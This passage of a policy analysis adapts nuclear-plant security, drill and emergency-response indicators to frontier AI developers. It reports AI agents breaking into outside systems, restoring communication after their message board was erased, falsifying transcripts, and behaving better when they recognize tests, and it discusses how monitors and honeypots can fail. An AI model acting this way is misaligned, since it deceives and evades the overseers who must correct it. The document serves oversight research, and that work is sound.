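The staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed two NRC exercises on each visit, because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack. The Commission kept the number at one but accepted the staff's proposal to give plants a larger part in writing the scenarios. Industry representatives are also developing a scoring method to cap scenario difficulty, which the NRC will evaluate before using it.

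The NRC argues that plants know their own sites best. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of its reactor office, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that their involvement would make scenarios more realistic and that the NRC would still choose the target. The agency is also dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective", which Groom thinks encouraged both sides to care more about winning than learning. The NRC estimates in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that the revised inspections will take about half the previous resources.

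Lyman argues that owners who run their own tests can tilt them in the defenders' favor, and calls the change to owner-run tests "legally dubious". A 2005 law requires the Commission to conduct security evaluations with force-on-force exercises at least every three years and to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results. Lawyers would have to judge whether watching a plant's own exercise satisfies that law. The practical objection is stronger, because a company that plans the attack on itself knows too much about it, even if someone else picks the target.

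Losing the labels also matters, because without a recorded outcome nobody will be able to calculate how the failure rate changes after the plants take over. An overseer of AI developers should instead choose the attackers and the difficulty of staged thefts itself, and record whether each theft succeeded. It can still let the developer's staff study the attack afterwards without fear of a fine.

### What developers have promised

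AI developers already make security commitments, but these don't follow a common standard. Mitch and colleagues report that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on government guidance, international standards, an accountants' audit scheme and earlier RAND work. The companies also differ in when they think stronger security is necessary and in which controls they plan to use. Two companies could therefore each meet their own standards but protect their weights to very different degrees.

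Companies have acted on some of their commitments. In 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections when it could not rule out that its latest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google strengthened its security after finding that a version of its Gemini model was approaching a threshold for help with damaging cyberattacks. In both cases the hazard triggered the defenses, as it should, but the company itself assessed both the hazard and the defenses. Mitch and colleagues also cite former employees at frontier developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a desire not to slow down.

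RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last, and outlined protections that would roughly achieve each one. The levels gave developers and officials a shared vocabulary. But they describe what a developer should build, and an overseer still has to find out whether it works. A company could install every protection listed for a high level and still fail a staged theft because nobody answered the alarm.

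Mitch and colleagues studied how to enforce such standards by comparing US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and card payments (seven by their count, though their table lists eight) and interviewing 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They outline three possible regimes for AI: mandatory federal standards, a security authorization for developers who sell to the government, and a certification run by the industry. A fourth option is voluntary cooperation without a formal regime.

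Of the three regimes, the study rates only the mandatory one as offering high security, including against attacks by foreign states. It would combine quarterly risk reports with audits, in-person inspections and break-in tests by the government. The two weaker regimes would rely on incident reports, vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors. The ratings are expert judgments because nobody can measure theft rates. The mandatory regime would also impose the highest costs, and the study warns that strict rules could favor large companies or slow American developers relative to foreign ones.

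Like the reactor scheme, its mandatory option combines a small amount of regular reporting with much more direct examination. Mitch and colleagues leave detailed security controls for later because standards in the field are still developing.

### Separate grades for containment and theft

The table grades one measure of containment, the count of known thefts, and the three best proxies for theft.

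| Test | Open routes found in a sandbox | Thefts discovered | People with access | Exit time | Staged thefts stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rate | Per route tested | No useful rate | Share of staff | Per terabyte | Per exercise |
| Quarterly reading | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a cost |
| Self-revealing | No | No | Mostly, from access records | No, hidden exits need a search | No |
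| Known risk | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Yes | Only if a copy turns up | Yes, by reviewing permissions | Yes, by sending test data | Yes |
| **Grade** | **Partial** | **None** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Partial** |

Containment gets a partial grade. An overseer can test a sandbox every quarter and compare developers if they all report the as-found result, meaning the result before any fixes. Neither sandbox tests nor the reactor coolant indicators are tied directly to risk. Containment falls short of the coolant indicators mainly because someone has to search for the gaps.

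Theft itself gets a grade of "none", whether the thief copies the model file or trains a new model on the original's answers. The defenses against theft get a partial grade. Among the measures of those defenses, staged thefts deserve the most weight because access lists and exit times describe only parts of the defense. The overseer should see all of the results, but publishing them by company would help thieves choose their first target. A reasonable compromise would be to follow the NRC's practice of disclosing only that some security result was worse than Green.

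## Emergency preparedness: drills, notification and response

Once the other defenses have failed, people have to recognize the emergency, tell the authorities and limit the damage. The NRC judges a plant's readiness mainly by drills, and AI developers can run drills too. But a reactor drill prepares staff for an agreed plan that also covers the response outside the plant, and no such plan exists for AI.

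### How the NRC scores emergency response

The drill indicator covers the three tasks in a plant's emergency plan: classification, notification and advice on protective action such as evacuation. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* lists four classes of emergency, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency".

*drill score = tasks done accurately and on time ÷ all chances to do them × 100%*

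The score covers the past eight quarters and includes real events. A plant is rated White if its score falls below 90%. NRC regulations give a plant 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the signs are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities.

The NRC first planned a separate indicator for each task. But its staff estimated that a plant with one reactor would have only about 60 chances a year across the three tasks, including about five to recommend protective action. They merged the indicators because all three tasks depend on the same training, procedures and equipment.

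The 90% threshold is poorly justified. NRC staff reviewed inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that a task had gone well unless inspectors had criticized it. They counted 51 failures in 1,410 tasks, a success rate of 96%. They then took the square root of this percentage as the standard deviation, subtracted the result, 9.7 points, and rounded up to 90%. Staff acknowledged that this method might not be rigorous, and it greatly overstates the variation. For a plant with 120 tasks over two years, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of less than 2 points. An average plant would therefore almost never fall below 90% by chance, but its performance could decline from 96% to 91% without any response from the NRC.

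The second indicator measures how many people have practiced:

*participation = key responders who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past eight quarters ÷ all key responders × 100%*

Industry representatives objected that the drill participation indicator measured activity and penalized plants with large response teams. The NRC wanted it anyway because a plant could otherwise send the same well-coached team to every drill. Participation counts only if the drill also contributes to the drill score, so a plant can't raise its participation figure with easy, ungraded sessions.

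Until the end of 2024, the third indicator was the share of public warning sirens that worked in regular tests. Local authorities are moving to a national alert system that doesn't depend on the plants' sirens, so the NRC expected to stop getting siren data. The replacement indicator counts emergency facilities and equipment that are out of service. This measures the plant's maintenance, and no current indicator measures whether a warning would reach the public.

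None of the three indicators has a Red threshold, because the NRC had no risk estimate that could justify closing a plant over a drill score. It leaves failures that serious to inspectors. Under a procedure dated July 2026, they independently observe the exercise each plant holds every two years, including the plant staff's critique afterwards.

### Drill scores for an AI developer

The three tasks translate fairly directly. An AI developer's staff have to decide how serious an alert is, notify the authorities and any victims, and take protective action on their own systems, by suspending a model or revoking access to it. Suppose a developer holds 12 drills in two years, with eight decisions in each:

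| Task | Chances | Done correctly and on time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the incident | 36 | 30 | 83% |
| Notify authorities and victims | 36 | 35 | 97% |
| Suspend a model or revoke access | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| **All tasks** | **96** | **86** | **89.6%** |

By the NRC's thresholds, this developer is just inside White. One more drill with eight correct decisions would raise its score to 94 out of 104, or 90.4%, and turn it Green. The NRC considered capping the number of drills that count, but decided against it because it wanted struggling plants to practice more. Counting every drill works only if the extra ones are as hard as the others, so an overseer of AI developers should write the scenarios. It should also see the three scores separately, because the combined figure hides a team that is good at notifying people but poor at recognizing events that require notification.

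Suppose the developer has 40 key responders and has drilled 34 of them, a participation rate of 85%. If it then hires ten more and drills none of them, the rate drops to 68%, well below the NRC's 80% threshold for White. The NRC counts everyone in post on the last day of the quarter, a rule that would be useful at companies that grow this quickly. The list of responders has to include whoever can halt a research project, such as the on-call staff who let OpenAI's security test continue on June 27.

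For each drill, a developer should also report how long it took to notify and how long it took to suspend a model or revoke access. The second needs a much shorter limit. According to KQED, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours during the July break-in. If this took ten hours, the agents averaged about 28 actions a minute and would have taken about 850 more during a half-hour meeting about whether to stop them.

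A fast suspension does little good if it doesn't last. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), citing OpenAI's researchers, says that the company's agents had used an internal message board since May 12, that OpenAI erased it in early July, and that the agents found another way to communicate three days later. The record of a drill or a real event should therefore include whether the agents were still stopped a week later.

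Mission Local reports that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a kill switch for stopping a model, but that the successor bill omitted the requirement.

### Drills in recognizing an emergency

People in a drill usually know that something is about to go wrong, which makes classifying an event easier than on a normal shift. OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the break-in and didn't understand them. An overseer could test whether staff would recognize such signs by adding invented alerts to the normal queue without telling the people on duty.

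Some of the alerts the overseer plants should be harmless, and the serious and harmless alerts need to be scored separately. Suppose 8 of 20 planted alerts are serious. A team that halts everything gets those 8 right and the 12 harmless ones wrong, for an overall score of 40%. A team that halts nothing scores 60%, although it would have let every serious incident continue.

Public reports of AI emergency exercises are scarce. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour tabletop exercise in which more than 50 experts from governments and companies talked through an invented AI security incident. It held a second that September and used both to develop a guide to sharing information, published in January 2025. The exercises were useful for finding out who should call whom, but talking through an incident doesn't test how quickly a tired engineer would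 stop a model. The agency didn't publish scores, and no frontier developer appears to have published any either.

Real incidents can fill some of the gap, since the NRC's drill score includes them. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to link it to OpenAI's own agents, then disclosed the link publicly the next day. The company would fail on classification but do well on notification, provided that the notification clock started only when it recognized the incident.

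### What the law requires developers to report

The legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents are much longer than a reactor's 15 minutes:

| Rule | When the clock starts | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours, for the same risk |
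| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware of the incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The California terms come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law. The EU deadlines, which apply to a first report, are from the code as published in July 2025.

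According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, starts the reporting clock at a better point than California's law does, because a company can't gain time by delaying its decision about whether an alert was an incident. Large developers must also give the state three contacts. One of the cheapest drills would be for an official to phone all three at night and record how long each takes to answer.

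Mission Local reported in September 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, so ARI's proposal and others like it impose no deadlines. Both states have prepared for a federal reporting rule by letting developers follow it instead of the state's own if a state office designates it as at least roughly as strict. New York would still get copies of the reports.

#### An incident that didn't count

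The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. California and New York use the same four categories of incident. Illinois does too, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

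Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the break-in at Hugging Face was arguably not reportable. They found it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every means available to complete a task. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be even harder to establish. California's emergency office reached a similar view. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

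METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts came out later in August. The finding makes it easier to argue that deception occurred, but doesn't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that a developer may need an investigation to learn whether it has to file the report that would prompt that investigation. They propose that reportable incidents include unexpected events and security failures even when nobody is hurt. The EU's five-day category is closer to this proposal, since a cybersecurity breach can qualify without an injury.

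OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated. But the annual review it requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of an incident.

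California learned more by investigating than it had from mandatory reports. On November 16 its attorney general sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had made only 27 of these incidents public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also accuses the company of withholding details from investigators (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). These are one side's claims, but if they are accurate, about two-thirds of the incidents would have been missing from any public count.

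Even if the break-in had been reportable, California's deadline would have been August 4, 15 days after OpenAI recognized the agents as its own and 24 days after the attack began. A notification drill with that deadline would be too easy. An overseer should set shorter limits for drills and require very little information in the first message. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first, and the details later, when a full report would distract people from containing the damage.

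### The missing off-site plan

A reactor's owner is responsible only for the plant itself. State and local officials decide whether to evacuate people or keep them indoors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) oversees preparedness beyond the site, in line with its general duty to coordinate civil emergency planning. Its agreement with the NRC, a copy of which is on CustomsMobile, sets out that duty. The NRC requires the on-site and off-site plans to meet 16 planning standards.

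Everyone involved in a nuclear plant's off-site emergency plan knows roughly what it is for. Radiation weakens with distance and time, so it helps to move people away, and within 50 miles officials can test food and water and remove what is unsafe. A report sponsored by the NRC proposes scoring local authorities on their drills and examining their plans and training only if they perform badly. This is reasonable where a good plan already exists. For AI, the plans and training would have to be examined first, because nobody could say what a good performance in a drill was.

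While a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can act alone. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. Agents that have spread to other companies' machines are harder to stop, but they still need computing power and working passwords. Cloud companies could shut down the machines and victims could cancel the passwords, if someone quickly told them which ones. An off-site plan for this case is possible and would look much like the response to an ordinary cyberattack.

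Emergency response is hardest when model weights have been copied, because a copy doesn't decay and there is no safe distance from it. Officials could ask hosting sites and cloud companies to remove copies they find, but a single private copy is enough to make more. The remaining measures protect possible targets. Software companies could hurry to fix the flaws the model is good at finding, and firms that make DNA to order could check their customers more strictly. These steps would reduce the damage without ending the emergency, and they might have to continue for years.

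No one is responsible for starting an emergency response to a frontier AI incident. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, and New York's office may send them to other government bodies. Neither law's reporting provisions direct the office to warn the companies or people at risk. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to issue such warnings. At present, a developer could score 100% on notification even if the official it reached had no response plan.

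An overseer therefore first needs a written plan for each kind of escape, with the name of whoever must act and what they need to be told. Drills can come afterwards. A tabletop exercise would be a good way to write the plan, since its main purpose is to find the points at which nobody knows what to do.

### Separate grades for on-site and off-site response

| Test | Drill decisions | Staff drilled | Time to notify | Time to suspend or revoke | Off-site response |
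|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No agreed plan |
| Rate | Per decision | Share of key staff | Share within the limit | Share within the limit | No |
| Quarterly reading | Yes, with regular drills | Yes | Yes, with regular drills | Yes, with regular drills | No |
| Self-revealing | No | Yes, from training records | No | No | No |
| Known risk | No | No | No | No | No |
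| Outside check | Yes, by observing | Yes | Yes, the recipient has a record | Yes, by observing | No |
| **Grade** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **None** |

The on-site measures carry over to frontier AI better than those of any other cornerstone. The NRC's own drill score would get the same grade. An overseer could start collecting the AI versions of these measures within a few months, without any advance in the science of AI risk.

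The off-site grade applies most strongly to model theft, where the developer can do little to limit the damage once the thief has copied the model. For misuse and for agents the developer still controls, suspending the model may be enough, and a good drill score matters much more than it does for theft.

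## Loss of control and automated AI research

Most of the measures so far rely on two assumptions that are not safe for loss of control and automated AI research. They assume that a system behaves the same way when someone is testing it, and that it changes little between reports. These assumptions suit a reactor, because a filter doesn't work better during a test and the reactor is much the same machine in April as it was in January. But a model that might escape its developer's control may behave differently during a test, and automated AI research can produce a more capable model, and so a larger hazard, between one quarterly report and the next.

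### One cause behind every failure

A reactor's defenses mostly fail for separate reasons. A burst pipe, for example, doesn't make the control room slower to notify the authorities. In a loss-of-control incident, however, a single model could take a harmful action, interfere with the monitor that should catch it, and mislead the staff who respond.

Suppose four defenses each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the model can defeat all four, that rises to about 1 in 100, and strengthening any one defense against ordinary faults barely lowers it. A developer could therefore have good figures in every row of the grid and still face a risk that doesn't appear in any of them.

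Delaney and colleagues point out that if AI models carry out some of the security controls, someone has to assess whether those models are trustworthy too.

The security cornerstone has a similar problem. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), argues that government agencies should treat the models they use as potential insiders, because the models have authorized access and could do damage with it, deliberately or by mistake. Most existing rules on insider threats refer to "a person" and so may not cover a model. The comparison is useful, but it understates one difference. Employees might go wrong separately, whereas if a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, every copy has the same tendencies.

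Automated research also involves every cornerstone, and it increases the hazard in the other columns of the grid. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes how automation could affect the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because faster research produces more work to check, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check it. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can help with the checking.

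### Means, motive and opportunity

In their guide to reporting on internal use, Delaney and colleagues want each report to make a *safety case*, a structured argument that the use is acceptably safe, and they sort the evidence as a detective might:

| | A model misbehaves on its own | An employee misuses a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Capability scores; how much research the model can do; how much of its reasoning people can read | How much more it helps with weapons than public models do; how well it resists jailbreaks |
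| **Motive** | Behavior in staged temptations; cheating on tasks; signs of deception inside the network; observed misbehavior | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged |
| **Opportunity** | Permissions; code that nobody reviews; how often monitors catch known bad behavior | Number of people at each level of access; logging; approval by more than one person |

The employee column mostly concerns model theft and misuse, which earlier sections covered. The model column is the closest thing available to a list of indicators for loss of control.

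#### Means

Most of the evidence on means comes from capability evaluations, so it fails the same-job test. An argument that a model is too weak to do harm also will not hold for long. Delaney and colleagues consider it the argument most likely to erode, since models keep improving.

A few items in the group do measure the developer's work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. If a developer rewards or penalizes that reasoning during training, it may no longer reliably show how the model reached its answer. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two occasions on which Anthropic did this by accident, affecting three of its models. An overseer could count such mistakes each quarter as a measure of how carefully a developer trains its models.

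#### Opportunity

Evidence on opportunity concerns the permissions and oversight surrounding the model. A developer can report the share of AI-written code that goes into use without human review, which models can run commands and with what permissions, and how often a monitor flags known bad behavior. Testers can also tell a model to try to get past the full set of controls and record how often it succeeds. Some developers train a model to misbehave to find out whether their monitoring catches it.

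These figures correspond to the mitigating systems and barriers cornerstones for reactors. Delaney and colleagues also propose that developers report false alarms, which a catch rate doesn't measure. Suppose agents take 10 million steps in a quarter, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful steps and 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 real alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so only one alert in about 1,100 is real. Staff who have to review that many alerts will start to skim them, and the 90% catch rate will then be a poor measure of how many harmful steps they notice.

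#### Motive

Delaney and colleagues argue that motive matters most in the long run, because a sufficiently capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, and they suggest several kinds of evidence.

Staged temptations, or "honeypots", give a model what looks like an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. The percentage of trials in which the model takes that chance is useful only if the model acts as it would outside the test.

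Models cheat on tasks, which researchers call *reward hacking*, often enough that researchers can count the cases. A model might write a program that passes every check but doesn't work. But nobody knows how much more dangerous a model is if it cheats on 4% of tasks instead of 2%. Researchers can also look inside the network for patterns that accompany deception, though they have no agreed unit for measuring these patterns.

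That leaves observed misbehavior, where the count depends on how hard the developer searches, as it does for agent incidents generally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records of security tests, which found three cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The scan had missed a set of records, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

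The wider search is reassuring, but Claude carried out its second stage, a review of 9.2 million flagged records. Anthropic was therefore relying on its own model to find misconduct by its own models. An overseer would want people or another developer's model to recheck a sample.

Another weakness of motive evidence is that a clean test result shows only that the model behaved well on that occasion. Evidence on means largely avoids this problem, because a model that passes a hard capability test has the ability being tested.

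### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Chan and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly recognize evaluations and adjust their behavior, so tests for misalignment may underestimate it. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists the same concern among the limitations and says that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

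This can reverse the apparent direction of change. In an invented case, two models behave well in every test they recognize:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behavior in real use | 1% of tasks | 2% of tasks |
| Tests that the model recognizes | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful behavior in tests | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The true rate doubles, while the measured rate falls by 60%. Rerunning old logs through a better monitor doesn't help, because the logs accurately describe what the model did in the test, and the model would have acted differently outside it.

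In AISI's security challenge, some agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, but newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the evaluation. Either would produce the same good score, so the score can't show which explanation is right.

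Making tests safer may make them easier for models to recognize. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions that AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. The change is sensible after a model put pressure on a real volunteer, but a sealed network looks less like the real world, and results from before and after the change are not comparable.

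A model's belief that it is in a test may also make its behavior worse. In Anthropic's four break-ins, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, so actions that would have been harmless in an exercise became real intrusions. The damage was real, but the incidents alone don't show what Claude would have done if it had known the systems were real, so they are ambiguous evidence about its motive.

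An overseer could ask developers to report, next to each behavior score, how often the model appeared to recognize the test. A 0.2% rate of harmful behavior deserves much less weight if the model appeared to recognize the test in 90% of runs than if it did so in 10%. But testers have to infer recognition partly from what the model writes, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so the reported recognition rate would probably be too low.

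Real use is another source of evidence. In March, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak. It relied partly on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without serious trouble. A model that only its developer has used has no such record. In July, Anthropic had not released its most capable model, which it called "Model 2".

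### METR's review of a "low" rating

Anthropic's August report covers February to July 2026. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The company's argument follows roughly the same order as Delaney and colleagues' list. On means, the company claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. On motive, it claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Finally, it claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it calls this only "somewhat likely" if there is unnoticed pervasive misalignment, the case in which safeguards would matter most.

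Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

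Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

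The doubt about the methods is serious because an overseer can't interpret a "low" rating without knowing how often the methods give one when the risk is high. In an invented example, an overseer initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high. The company's methods give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the overseer's estimate only to about 16%. If the methods gave a "low" rating in 5% of high-risk cases instead, the estimate would fall to about 1%.

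The reviewers agreed because capabilities were limited, which is also the kind of reason that stops applying soonest. A rating based on limited capabilities has to be redone for each stronger model, while one based on good monitoring might last longer.

Inspectors would need more access than these reviewers had. METR expects different terms in future, and it has already assessed several developers together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the risks from agents inside those companies. One evaluator can therefore examine several developers in the same period, which an overseer would need to compare them.

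The table grades the three kinds of evidence about the model itself.

| Test | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | Mostly no, it measures the hazard | Partly, since training shapes it | Yes |
| Rate | Per test task | Per staged test, which may not match real use | Per change, step or attempt |
| Quarterly reading | Yes | Only in tests | Yes |
| Self-revealing | No | No | Partly, from permission and review records |
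| Known risk | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Yes, by repeating the tests | Of the test, but not of behavior outside it | Yes |
| **Grade** | **Outside the grid** | **None** | **Partial** |

### What researchers could count in automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and development (R&D). Some describe how much of the work AI does, such as its scores on research tasks or the share of R&D spending that goes to computing power. Others describe how well people supervise it. The table lists six, with Chan and colleagues' feasibility ratings.

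| Metric | What it measures | Feasibility | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys about AI's usefulness | Extent of automation | High | Self-reported gains may not match real output |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Automation, and people available to supervise | Moderate to high | Numbers can rise before full automation |
| How researchers spend their time | Automation, and time spent on review | Moderate | Doesn't capture mental effort |
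| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Strength of oversight | Low to moderate | Staged attempts may differ from real ones |
| Defects in AI work, by level of human review | Oversight achieved | Low to moderate | Some defects appear long afterwards |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Need for oversight | Low to moderate | Many may go undetected |

Surveys and capability tests are easy to run, but they mostly measure how large the hazard is. The metrics that most directly test whether supervision works are hard to collect. An overseer who relied on the easy metrics would learn how fast a company was automating its research without learning much about whether it was doing so safely.

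Even easily collected figures are hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher expressing a personal view that some colleagues dispute, examines Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before. A developer could also reach the eightfold figure if its agents wrote needlessly long programs.

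The defect metric is the most promising for an overseer, who can use it to estimate how much human review helps. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pieces of AI work that a person reviewed in full and finds that 20 had serious defects after they went into use. In another 1,000 that only software checked, it finds 50. Human review appears to prevent serious defects in 30 of every 1,000 pieces. The comparison is fair only if the developer assigns work to the two kinds of review at random. Otherwise, staff would probably give the riskiest work to people, which would make human review look less effective than it is.

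Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would be concerned if a company used AI more in high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI work. They recommend confidential reporting to governments for some of the more revealing figures, including AI's role in such decisions and its attempts at subversion, perhaps with totals for the whole industry.

### How much can change in a quarter

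METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted to measure how fast the hazard is growing at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

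METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results. The estimate depends on how the analysts treat the data:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period | Progress in three months, at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 times | 3.3 months |
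| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 4.2 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 5.7 months |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 times | 8.7 months |

The right-hand column is the speed multiplied by three. If the main estimate is correct, a quarterly report now covers nearly as much progress as a half-yearly report did before. Developers would have to file about every seven weeks to keep the progress between reports the same.

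METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

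The estimate is useful, but it would make a bad performance indicator because a company that doubles its pace and triples its checking may be safer than a slow and careless one. It is best used to decide how often to review the other indicators.

#### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

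The company's reason is credible, since describing what speeds up research also tells others how to do it. Outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgment, though. An AI overseer with legal powers could see everything and publish a grade, much as the NRC does for security, but other experts couldn't check the grade.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a public summary can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both statements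 are accurate, but readers of the public one would probably have imagined a comfortable margin below two.

In May, METR (2026) wrote that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

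By then the models METR had reviewed were almost four months old. If the company was moving at twice its earlier pace, it had made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in nearly eight months.

### What developers would have to file

ARI's proposal for federal law borrows from the reports that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each large developer would disclose the state of its automated research every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The four-day filings are essential because quarterly reports are too infrequent to keep up with sudden progress. Delaney and colleagues similarly propose a new safety case within 14 days if events seriously undermine the old one, with quarterly reports as a backstop against many small changes.

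ARI wants the filings to rely on auditable figures, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Developers could also include estimates, like the number of human research hours the AI's work replaced, but these would carry less weight.

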